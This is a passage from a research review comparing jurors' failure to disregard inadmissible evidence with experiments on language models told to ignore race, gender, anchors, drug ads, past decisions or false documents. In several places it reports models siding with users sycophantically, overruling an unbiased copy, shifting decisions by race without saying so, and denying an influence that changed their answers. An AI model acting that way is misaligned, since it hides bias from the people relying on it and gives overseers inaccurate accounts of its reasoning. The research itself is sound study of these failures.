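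The second study compared four groups of mock jurors (624 people), and its results are hard to interpret. The old conviction had no detectable effect when nobody objected to it, so there was almost no influence for the instructions to remove. The four groups didn't differ significantly overall. Jurors who got only the plain instruction had 1.47 times the odds of convicting compared with those who got the full package, but this difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

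The group with the package also had the lowest conviction rate, below even the group that never heard about the conviction. That may be chance. But in part of the package, a defence lawyer says that the state has a weak case, which could make jurors doubt the prosecution whether or not they had heard anything inadmissible. Separating this effect from jurors disregarding the evidence would require a group that got the package without the evidence, and the study had none. Similarly, if a bank gave its model a long speech about fairness, the speech might change the model's decisions whether or not the model had seen information it was supposed to ignore.

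### The case for imperfect instructions

Sklansky thinks lawyers have given up on these instructions too quickly. Judges ask jurors not to use the evidence, rather than to forget it, which would be hopeless. All legal rules assume that people can base a decision on some facts and set others aside, so if nobody could do this, the problem would affect law as a whole. Jurors also have an advantage over a judge who sits alone, because they reason aloud together and can stop each other from relying on forbidden evidence.

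He also objects to the standard that critics apply. Trials are full of errors from bad memories, poor lawyers and tired jurors, and he thinks an instruction is good enough if the evidence's remaining influence doesn't add noticeably to those errors. A rule meant to encourage some behaviour outside court may also work even if the excluded evidence still has some influence. For example, clients will probably still talk to their lawyers if a court is much less likely to use what they say, even without a guarantee that it won't.

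This is the best available argument that a good instruction is usually enough, and it applies fairly well to models. The bank's current loan officers also know about family money. If that knowledge influences an instructed model less than it influences them, the bank has improved on its current system, even if the model doesn't match a blinded baseline.

The comparison with juries is weaker in one respect, because a jury decides one case and disbands, and the next jury will have different weaknesses. But a bank may use the same model with the same prompt on every application it receives. Any small influence left over from information the model was told to ignore would then push thousands of decisions in the same direction instead of averaging out.

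Kassin and Sommers's figures are also a problem for Sklansky, because few people would dismiss the effect that remained after the instruction as background noise. The instruction did work in his sense, since it removed 24 of the 55 percentage points that the recording added to the conviction rate. But it left a defendant more than twice as likely to be convicted as he would have been without the recording.

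### Why people fail, and whether a model could fail the same way

*Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014) divides the usual explanations for why jurors fail to disregard inadmissible evidence into unwillingness and inability. Unwilling jurors may resent being told what to think. In one experiment the paper describes, mock jurors who got a firm warning reported a greater desire to consider the evidence than those who got none. A transformer's computation has no obvious counterpart to resentment, although a model trained on human writing could imitate it.

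Jurors may also refuse to ignore evidence because they want the right verdict and see the reason for excluding it as a technicality. This motive has a closer counterpart in models, since much of their training rewards correct answers. If that training outweighs the instruction, a model should behave like the mock jurors in the wiretap case, ignoring the inaudible recording but still using the one made without a warrant. But developers also train models to follow instructions, and jurors get no comparable training. Which kind of training has more influence could vary between models.

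Another explanation is that trying to suppress a thought brings it back. Daniel Wegner and his colleagues told students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of it more than once a minute. When later allowed to think about it, they did so more often than students who hadn't first suppressed it. Wegner theorized that people have to keep a thought accessible to check that they aren't having it, and that this checking brings the thought to mind when they are busy with something else.

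A model doesn't need to keep the thought accessible, because the text is in its context whether or not it tries to suppress it. It also has no later period of free thought in which the bear could return, unless the conversation continues. The effect of an extra mention could carry over to models, though, since an instruction to ignore the parents' wealth mentions it again. This is close to the worry Holtzman and West raise about forbidden words. Whether this happens inside the network is a separate question from how it happens in people.

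Wilson and colleagues add a cause that others had overlooked, which is that jurors may take a lawyer's objection as a sign that the testimony is important. In earlier experiments the objection always came with the testimony, so researchers couldn't separate their effects. Wilson and colleagues did separate them, and found that objections made jurors rely more on incriminating testimony, while random interruptions made them rely on it less. A model could plausibly draw the same inference from an instruction to ignore information, since people rarely forbid the use of something that doesn't matter. Researchers could test this by replacing the instruction with an unrelated remark of equal length.

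The explanation with the closest parallel in a transformer is that jurors absorb the evidence into a story. They build an account of what happened rather than weighing each item separately, and that account affects how they understand everything else. In a classic experiment by Solomon Asch, people heard a list of adjectives describing someone. When the list began with "intelligent", they read "impulsive" and "critical" in a positive light. When the same list began with "envious", they read those words as signs of a difficult character. Removing the first adjective afterwards would not restore a neutral reading of the rest.

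A juror who hears an inadmissible confession may interpret other testimony in light of it. Similarly, a language model computes its stored states for later text with an unwanted passage already in view, and Li and colleagues call that later text contaminated. Jurors can also reinterpret testimony they heard before the confession, whereas in a standard transformer the confession can't alter the stored states of text that precedes it. If contamination is the main problem, a model should find evidence easier to disregard when it comes last in the prompt. This advantage may disappear if the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because that reasoning comes after the confession and can build an account of the case around it.

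People also hold on to explanations they have made up themselves. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were given made-up scores. They later learned that the scores meant nothing, but those with high scores still expected to do well at that kind of task. One had decided that she was good at it because she enjoyed Sylvia Plath's poetry. A model's own earlier summaries can have the same effect as her explanation, but somebody can find a summary in the context and delete it.

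### A trial can't be rerun

The biggest difference between a juror and a model is that the model can be run again without the information it was told to ignore. A juror can't unhear testimony. A court can declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors, but this is expensive and courts avoid it, so a judge who gives an instruction that may not work is usually choosing it over doing nothing. The bank can delete the sentence about the parents and rerun the model at almost no cost, so it has less reason than a judge to rely on an instruction.

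Wistrich and colleagues propose that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over documents while another decides the case. The second judge would be like a fresh copy of a model that never saw the text. Some judges in the privilege experiment also wanted to hand the case to another judge, and one drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labeled it "recuse self" and ticked it. The drawback is that the second judge has to learn the case from the beginning, which is more work for a person than for a model that only has to read the file.

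Splitting the work this way also helps because somebody has to read a document to decide whether it is admissible. A judge sitting alone is exposed to the document while making that ruling, but one copy of a model can make the ruling and pass only the admissible material to another. The approach is less attractive when a model has already worked for hours with the text in its context, because a clean rerun means repeating all the work done since the text was added.

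The experiments on judges compare different people, so they can show that the tape swayed judges as a group but not which judges it swayed. With a language model, researchers can rerun the same model without the evidence, so they can test whether the evidence swayed that particular model.

This weakens arguments from the human record about what to do with models, whichever side makes them. Even if jurors were excellent at disregarding evidence, deleting it might still be safer for a model. And courts have kept the instruction despite jurors' failures, mainly because they have nothing better.

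### Models as judges and jurors

Several groups have put language models in the roles of judges and jurors. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varies whether the defendant seems sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had, and Posner and Saran could not prompt it to behave more like the judges.

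Without being told to, GPT-4o ignored a sympathetic portrait that was legally irrelevant but influenced professionals. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants models to disregard information. But a sympathetic portrait has no bearing on what the law requires, so a model that reasons from precedent has no reason to use it. A wiretapped confession is different because it bears directly on whether the defendant committed the crime.

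GPT-4o looked less steady in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), which changed only the order of the evidence. The researchers used simplified translations of six real Polish criminal cases and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. The incriminating evidence came before the exonerating evidence in half of the runs and after it in the other half. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings, and to a lesser degree those of the newer GPT-5.2, even though the facts were the same. Asking for a provisional rating halfway through also changed the final one, though not in the pattern that people show.

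Bessis and colleagues then tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or giving reasons, but none reliably removed the effects. These prompts only asked for good judgment in general, and a specific order to ignore a named fact might work better. Still, the result counts against the idea that telling a model to be careful is enough to make it correct for an influence. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which builds a set of controversial criminal cases for simulated juries, reports that early impressions of a case tend to persist, as they also do in people.

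Another comparison found that models reproduce jurors' ratings poorly. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four redacted confessions were on a ten-point scale. Redaction is how courts remove information from the context jurors see. They also asked three models to answer as jurors with the same demographic profiles. The human ratings differed from the group average by a mean of 2.03 points. The models' errors were larger, at 2.52 for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude tended to rate the confessions as much less incriminating than people did, and Gemini as somewhat more.

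The article's title comes from an early trial run in which one system produced the lead character of *The Office*, a white man in his forties who managed a paper company in Scranton, Pennsylvania. Harrington and Stillwell got closer to the human ratings by training an open model on their jurors' answers. None of this tests whether models can disregard information, but it does mean that a model shouldn't be expected to reproduce a percentage from a jury study.

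Verdicts alone may not show whether a model has disregarded inadmissible evidence. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) had models judge sexual assault cases that human mock jurors had judged before. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 63.56 out of 100, compared with 58.82 for the people, but they returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the people. A model this reluctant to convict might raise its estimate of guilt considerably after reading an inadmissible confession and still return the same verdict.

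A search of recent preprints found no experiment that gives a model inadmissible evidence, orders it to disregard that evidence, and compares the result with the same model's baseline without the evidence. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since the wiretap case already supplies four versions of the prompt. A fifth could omit the recording but include a general order to disregard anything the police obtained without a warrant, to show the effect of the order alone. Researchers would record the model's probability of guilt as well as its verdict. If the model returned to its baseline for the inaudible recording but not for the recording made without a warrant, it would be responding to the reliability of the evidence, and the judge's order would have little effect.

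## Hiring, lending and other decisions: instructions compared with true ignorance

Nobody seems to have tested models on inadmissible evidence in this way, but several groups have run similar experiments on loans, jobs and scholarships, usually telling the model to ignore an applicant's race or gender. The results depend heavily on the measure of success. Some researchers check whether the model treats groups equally, and others check whether each applicant gets the answer the model would have given without that information. An instruction can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

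### Early success with group averages

Tamkin and colleagues used the first measure in 2023. In one of their most effective prompts, they told Claude 2.0 that the full profile was there only because of "a technical quirk in our system". They then asked the model to imagine the profile without the person's protected characteristics and give the decision it would make on that version, which is the blinded answer. With this prompt, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of approval to about 54%.

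To see whether its prompts distorted the model's decisions, the study compared the model's answers with and without each prompt. For this prompt, the correlation was about 92%. But the model could see everyone's race, gender and age when it gave the original answers, so they aren't a blinded baseline. Correlation also misses any change that affects everybody equally.

### The same scenarios with a blinded baseline

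Christian and Mazor took these scenarios and added the missing comparison. They first had to fix the questions, because a language model had written a separate version for each combination of age, race and gender, and the versions differed in other ways too. Among 60-year-old military recruits, for example, the white woman was described as "elderly" and the Black woman as "young". Of the groups of questions that should have differed only in race, 91% contained some other difference. These unintended differences may explain some of the discrimination in the 2023 study, but probably not most of it, since a prompt about protected characteristics removed nearly all of the discrimination.

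They dropped five of the 70 scenarios, including one about whether to suspend a person's account, where "yes" is unfavorable to that person. The other 65 became templates. Filling them in with every combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts, which used "they" and left out race and gender, served as the blinded baseline. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from China. Both are well behind current systems.

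The researchers tried three one-line instructions and one longer procedure. In the longer procedure, the model sees the full scenario, then a correctly redacted copy that appears to be its own rewrite. The user then asks it to imagine that it never saw the original and to consider only the copy. The table gives the average absolute difference in log odds between a model's answer and its blinded baseline.

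| What the prompt added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| A question about what it would have decided had it not known | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy below the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blinded answers. The question that asks most directly for the blinded answer had the worst result.

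On the same prompts, the average differences between groups mostly shrank. Both models still favoured Black applicants under all three one-line instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. With the redacted copy, Christian and Mazor could no longer detect any effect of race or gender in either model. The redacted copy was the best of the four methods by the group measure but the second worst by distance from the baseline.

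In some scenarios, the preference also reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men of every race, by an average of 0.67 in log odds. When the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen slightly favoured women in the same scenario, but favoured men when the prompt told it not to discriminate.

### Does the distance come from race and gender or from the wording?

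As in the invented loan example, the distance could come from the facts the model was told to disregard or from the wording of the instruction. The study lacks the instruction-only control that would separate the two, but its results suggest that the wording contributes a lot.

Both models became more likely to say yes when the prompt told them to ignore race and gender. If an instruction raises the chances of applicants of every race and gender, a preference for some groups over others can't fully explain the change. The redacted copy also moved the average answer, towards yes in GPT-4.1 and towards no in Qwen, although the researchers found no differences between groups. However, their test averages across scenarios, so opposite preferences could cancel out.

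The published prompts would allow a better test. Each scenario has eight versions that differ only in race and gender and carry the same instruction. The distance from the baseline therefore has two components:

answer − blinded baseline = (answer − average of the eight answers) + (average of the eight answers − blinded baseline)

If the first component is large, the model is distinguishing between applicants by race or gender, because the instruction is worded the same way in all eight versions. The second component is harder to interpret because it could come from the instruction or from any mention of race and gender. Some of it can appear without any instruction, since GPT-4.1 was already 3.85 from its baseline when it was given none.

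If the second component is large and the first is close to zero, the model treats applicants alike but approves too many or too few of them, which the bank could correct by changing its cutoff. No single cutoff would help if the model favoured some groups over others.

When a model is nearly certain, its log odds can also change a lot without changing its decision. An increase from 4 to 8, for example, only raises the probability of a yes from 98.2% to 99.97%. Tamkin and colleagues chose log odds because percentages can hide a bias when almost everyone gets a yes. But the bank can't tell from an average distance of 9.24 how many applicants would get a different decision.

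The study is therefore good evidence that these instructions don't reproduce the blinded answer, but much weaker evidence that they make models rely more on race and gender.

### Instructions in a more realistic hiring process

Comparing groups under the same instruction avoids much of the wording problem. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this for interview decisions. It changed the names and other signals of race and gender in otherwise identical applications, and tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

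The instructions worked in simple prompts like those of earlier studies. The four open models in the main comparison had gaps of at most about 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. With a description of Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of between 6 and 9 points. When gaps appeared, they consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

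The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps remained about as large after they removed it. Asking models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in that test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested the instruction on a short prompt would have had no warning of either change.

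Redaction has problems here too, because a résumé without a name can still reveal race to the model. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Open models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An employer may have a legitimate reason not to redact the college.

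The bias did not show in the models' explanations. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, but it never mentioned race or gender as a factor in its written reasoning.

Every prompt in the main comparison contained an anti-bias instruction, so the results show that a gap between Black and white candidates remained under the instruction, but not whether the instruction had reduced it. The instruction may even have helped create the gap, since it favored Black candidates. Without a blinded baseline, it is also unclear whether the models raised the chances of Black candidates, lowered those of white candidates, or did both.

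### Asking a copy that never saw the information

In the second half of their study, Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its reply. Using the tool was optional, and the models usually didn't use it. When instructed to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When asked what they would have decided if they hadn't known the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Both models almost never used it when told not to discriminate or when given no instruction about bias.

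The models' redactions were often incomplete. Under the instruction to ignore, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its question to the copy, but 33% of its questions contained "he" or "she", as did 78% of Qwen's. Some questions left out the decision itself, even though the copy could not read the earlier conversation. Together, these rates imply that GPT-4.1 got a properly blinded second opinion in at most about one case in six, and Qwen in about one in fifteen.

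The researchers then wrote correct redactions themselves, to see what the models would do with a properly blinded reply. They put the tool call and the copy's reply into the conversation and measured the final answer. The overall probability of yes is:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after the copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after the copy's no)

Suppose the blinded copy approves a loan 70% of the time. If the first model keeps 98% of those approvals and reverses 4% of the refusals, the final approval probability is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.04, or 69.8%, almost the same as the blinded copy's.

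Both models mostly followed the copy. Under all three one-line instructions, their answers came closer to the blinded baseline than with no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained. The copy therefore did well on both measures, which none of the instructions did alone. The setup partly guarantees this success, since a model that repeats its copy's answer will match it. It is also unclear why the first model should make the final decision when the bank could use the copy's answer directly.

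### When models overrule the copy

Another set of prompts shows the risk of leaving the final decision to a model that has seen the information it should disregard. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contains both people's accounts and asks the model to take a side. Only the order of the accounts and which one the user claims as their own change between versions. The model should disregard which side the user is on.

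Both models strongly favoured the user. Switching the label from "their side" to "my side" raised support for the same position by an average of 16.10 in log odds for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but telling it not to be sycophantic (not to side with the user just to please them) produced a shift of 5.94 against the user.

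That last result is clearer evidence of overcorrection than anything in the race and gender experiment. Both versions of each dispute contained the same instruction, so a general change in GPT-4.1's answers would have cancelled out when the two were compared. The model gave a position less support because it belonged to the user.

For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced "me" and "them" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias far more than any instruction did, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy agreed with the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen showed a similar difference, with 94% and 89%. But the paper also reports an overall rate of 85% for Qwen, which can't be right if both of those figures are.

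Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had the unbiased answer and rejected it. But the first model still had the user's identity in its context, and may instead have treated the copy's reply as one opinion to weigh against its own biased one. Either way, an override leaves a record, so the bank could have somebody review every case in which the two answers differ.

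### Numbers that a model should ignore

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. It is convenient for testing instructions to disregard information, because researchers can show a model a low or a high number and compare its answers.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions from a prediction game. One asks for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The prompt gives the temperature a week earlier, which is useful, and then a prediction from someone at the game company, either 60°F or 76°F. For the twelve questions with predictions of this kind, they also told GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the hint contained an expert's answer and instructed them to ignore it.

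On average, the instruction did not reduce the predictions' influence. That influence can be measured as the gap between a model's answers after seeing the low and high predictions, divided by the gap between the predictions themselves. A model that copied whichever prediction it saw would score 100%. Averaged over the twelve questions in Lou and Sun's results, GPT-4 scored 88% without the instruction and 89% with it, while GPT-4o's score rose from 78% to 88%. The instruction did help on a few questions, including one where GPT-4o's score fell from 34% to 16%.

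The wording may have backfired by telling the models that the prediction came from an expert, which gave them a reason to trust it. Jurors may similarly take a lawyer's objection as a sign that the testimony matters. An expert's prediction is also useful evidence, so the models had to ignore information that could have improved their answers.

Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better than telling it to ignore one. On eight of the twelve questions, its answer without any prediction lay between the low and high predictions, and its answer with both in the prompt was close to that original answer. On the other four, both predictions shifted its answer in the same direction, and the bias remained. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also suggests adding more balanced information to the context, and reports that anchoring was mildest in reasoning models.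 The bank would find it hard to balance the information about the parents' wealth, because there is no obvious opposite fact to add.

### An experiment with the missing control

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade other models' writing. These graders often see a score from an earlier round. In the main experiment, models graded the same 20 texts with and without a claim that the text was a revision and a random earlier score below the pass mark. Seven of eight models gave lower grades on average when the prompt included this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points on a five-point scale.

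They tested GPT-4.1 on one summary, warning it not to let earlier scores or revision details influence its judgment. They also gave this warning when the prompt contained no such details, a control that the race and gender experiment lacked.

| GPT-4.1's average score out of 5 | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier score in the prompt | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Earlier score in the prompt | 3.82 | 4.04 |
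| Difference | −0.43 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the score by about 0.25 even when there was no earlier grade to ignore (the top-right figure). Compared with that higher score, the earlier grade lowered the score as much as it did without the warning. If we compared the instructed answer only with the blinded baseline of 4.25, the warning would look fairly successful, because the answer is just 0.20 lower, less than half of the original drop. The wording made the instruction look better than it was here, whereas in the race and gender experiment it may have made instructions look worse.

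Without the warning, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. The warning removed this effect, but the new score was still lower whenever the prompt contained an earlier one. GPT-4.1 may have ignored the number while still marking the text down for having needed revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues can't confirm this, because this test included no prompts that gave the revision details without a score. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step worsened the total effect to −0.63.

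The same kind of warning worked much better when GPT-4.1 had to sort real marketing messages into three categories. The researchers took 219 messages that an earlier system had classified correctly and told GPT-4.1 that the system had chosen a particular wrong category. This lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. The label still changed some individual answers, though. Of the 163 messages that GPT-4.1 classified correctly with the warning and no label, seven changed to the wrong category when the label was added. Without the warning, 17 of 167 did.

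The warning was less effective on 222 messages that the earlier system had got wrong. Without the warning, showing GPT-4.1 the wrong label cut the share it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. With the warning, the share still fell, from 29.7% to 22.5%. Perhaps the label had more influence because these messages were harder to classify. Together, these experiments support only the narrow claim that a good instruction can be enough for one task and fail on another, even with the same model and almost the same aim.

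### Drug advertisements and other outside influences

Much of the text that influences a model's decisions comes with no instruction about how to use it. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or just after a clearly labelled advertisement for a real drug. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers with the advertisement and 35% without it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% without the advertisement to 100% with it.

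The answers often looked reasonable, because the models were choosing among several appropriate treatments. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of poor treatments. In a sample of longer answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. However, their justifications for choosing an advertised drug repeated 53% of the advertisement's claims, according to HealthDay (2026).

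Shryock and HealthDay both describe only a comparison between cases with and without the advertisement, and neither mentions a version with an instruction to ignore it. The study therefore measures the advertisement's influence, but not how much of that influence would have remained after such an instruction.

A model that does mention the unwanted text may still be wrong about its effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between groups of people in moral dilemmas and similar tests. Short additions to the prompt, such as a sentence saying which group the user preferred, shifted choices by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the test. Some additions had the opposite of their intended effect, especially often with GPT-5.2 when it answered without reasoning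 first. The researchers then asked models about a sample of their choices. In 78% of the cases where the addition had backfired, the model correctly identified it but denied that it had made any difference. There is the same reason to doubt a model's claim that it ignored the parents' wealth when assessing a loan.

Past decisions can also influence new ones. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on refund and insurance requests. The prompt told the models to apply written criteria to the facts, but it also included three similar past cases. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases ended in denial, and in all six when the researchers changed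 only those decisions to approvals.

Across 65 close calls, this change raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers had selected requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied, so these figures don't apply to ordinary requests. The past cases were also near-copies of the new request, and when they were based on a different request, the effect on DeepSeek was only about 9 points. The models could reasonably use the past cases as guidance, so following them was not disobedience. But the recorded decisions still had a large effect, even though the prompt told the models to decide by the written criteria.

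Yao and colleagues also found that removing the past decisions, while keeping the facts of the past cases, did not restore the answer that the model would have given without those cases. The facts had their own influence, in the opposite direction from the decisions. When the past cases deserved approval and no decisions were shown, DeepSeek approved the new request about 22 points less often than when the search for past cases had returned nothing. The new request may have looked weak beside them.

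## False text and hypothetical premises: knowledge-conflict and counterfactual studies

If a model already answers a factual question correctly, researchers can put a false statement in its context and check whether it still gives the right answer. Studies of lending and hiring can only compare a model's answers with one another, because a loan application has no right answer to check against.

### How a knowledge-conflict experiment works

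These experiments create a knowledge conflict, in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training and stores in its weights). Researchers first ask a question without added context, use the answer as the blinded baseline, and keep the question only if that answer is correct. They then insert a false statement, ask again, and count how often the answer changes to match the statement.

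*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) includes a multiple-choice question about the value of x << 3 in Python when x is 1. The operator doubles x three times, so the answer is 8. The options, labelled A to D, are 1, 3, 8 and 9, and the prompt ends with a false hint that the answer is B. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B explained the operator correctly, but miscalculated the result as 4 and chose B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B objected to the hint, calculated 8 and chose C.

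The smaller model's response shows why it matters what the model answers without the hint. Since 4 wasn't among the options, the hint may have replaced a right answer, or it may only have decided the model's answer to a question it would have got wrong anyway.

One correct unaided answer doesn't reliably show that a model can answer a question, because models choose their words partly at random and can be right by luck. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, selected maths questions that each model had answered correctly, then ran them again with nothing added. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 98.0% right on the rerun, but the tiny Llama-3.2-1B got only 71.7%. Using 100% as the baseline would therefore have overstated how many later errors the false text caused. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept only questions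 that every model in their study answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of the 142 otherwise suitable questions.

### When a model should follow the text

A model that adopts a false statement hasn't necessarily failed. People who supply a document usually want an answer based on it, often because it is newer than the model's training data. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) included questions about recent news, and GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without the article and 97.1% with it. A model that ignored every document would do perfectly on a test made only of false ones but would be of little use for recent news. Some "false" statements are also true under the user's rules. Feng and colleagues give the example of 7 + 1 = 10, which is correct in base 8.

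A knowledge-conflict experiment tests whether a model can disregard text only if someone tells the model that the text shouldn't count, or if the model can recognise this itself. Absurd claims are easy to recognise, but the only clue to a well-written forgery is that it contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model can't always determine which of the two is out of date. Most of these experiments don't instruct the model to disregard the text, so they measure how much the text influences the model, not how much influence remains after such an instruction.

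### ClashEval: implausible text and confident models

Wu and colleagues wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving dates by up to a century. The name Bob Green became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

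The first two columns below cover cases where the model's unaided answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Kept its own right answer | Accepted a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
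| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but two patterns have held up better. Models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. They also adopted it less often when they had been confident in their unaided answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. In the steepest case, each additional 10 percentage points of confidence was associated with a 4.5-point lower adoption rate.

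Neither pattern helps the bank much, because the sentence about the parents is plausible and the model has no stored answer about this applicant to be confident in.

GPT-4 also relied less on the document when the prompt encouraged it to use reasonable judgment than when the prompt required strict adherence. This is modest evidence that instructions can change how much weight a model gives its context, although neither prompt told the model to ignore the document.

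Wu and colleagues also tried a fix that doesn't rely on instructions. They ran the model with and without the document, put the two sets of confidence scores on a common scale, and kept the answer with the higher score. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also stuck to its own wrong answer despite a correct document in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%. The method needs an answer produced without the document for every question, so it is closer to asking a fresh copy of the model than to telling a model to disregard something.

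### Newer models and better forgeries

Studies of knowledge conflict differ widely on how often models follow the context over their own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped names in a passage, and models held to their own knowledge 47% of the time. In a later study, models followed the context 96% of the time. The review attributes the gap to the later study's better evidence, which consisted of fluent documents written to support the false answer. It also cites a test in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that relied on its own knowledge, but 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

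Luo and colleagues had a language model write documents defending plausible wrong answers to exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They tested five models in use in 2026 on these questions and documents: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the multiple-choice version, most answers followed the false document. The models followed false text less often on an older set of conflicts, and least often on the FaithEval set, whose claims are openly contrary to fact.

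Only about a third of responses told the user that the document conflicted with the model's own answer. Those responses were much more likely to keep the model's answer. The most common failure was to follow the document without mentioning the conflict. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes pointed out the conflict but still gave the document's answer. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their replies, and users may never see the reasoning.

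The study then gave the models realistic tasks based on the same documents, such as writing an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 more often refused. Overall, the five models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors a user is also least likely to catch.

As a control, Luo and colleagues repeated the tasks with documents that supported the right answer. The models still sometimes flagged a conflict, though far less often, so a few of the warnings about false documents may also have been false alarms.

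None of these prompts told the model that the document might be wrong, and Luo and colleagues leave open how much a prompt could help. Under the study's selection rule, all five models already knew the correct answers, so the results weaken the hope that a capable model will disregard false text without being told to.

### Telling the model to correct the error

Feng and colleagues took 400 maths questions and added plausible but wrong equations to each, made by changing a number, changing an operation or swapping two quantities. In one condition, they instructed the model in the prompt to correct any misinformation and included examples of how to do it.

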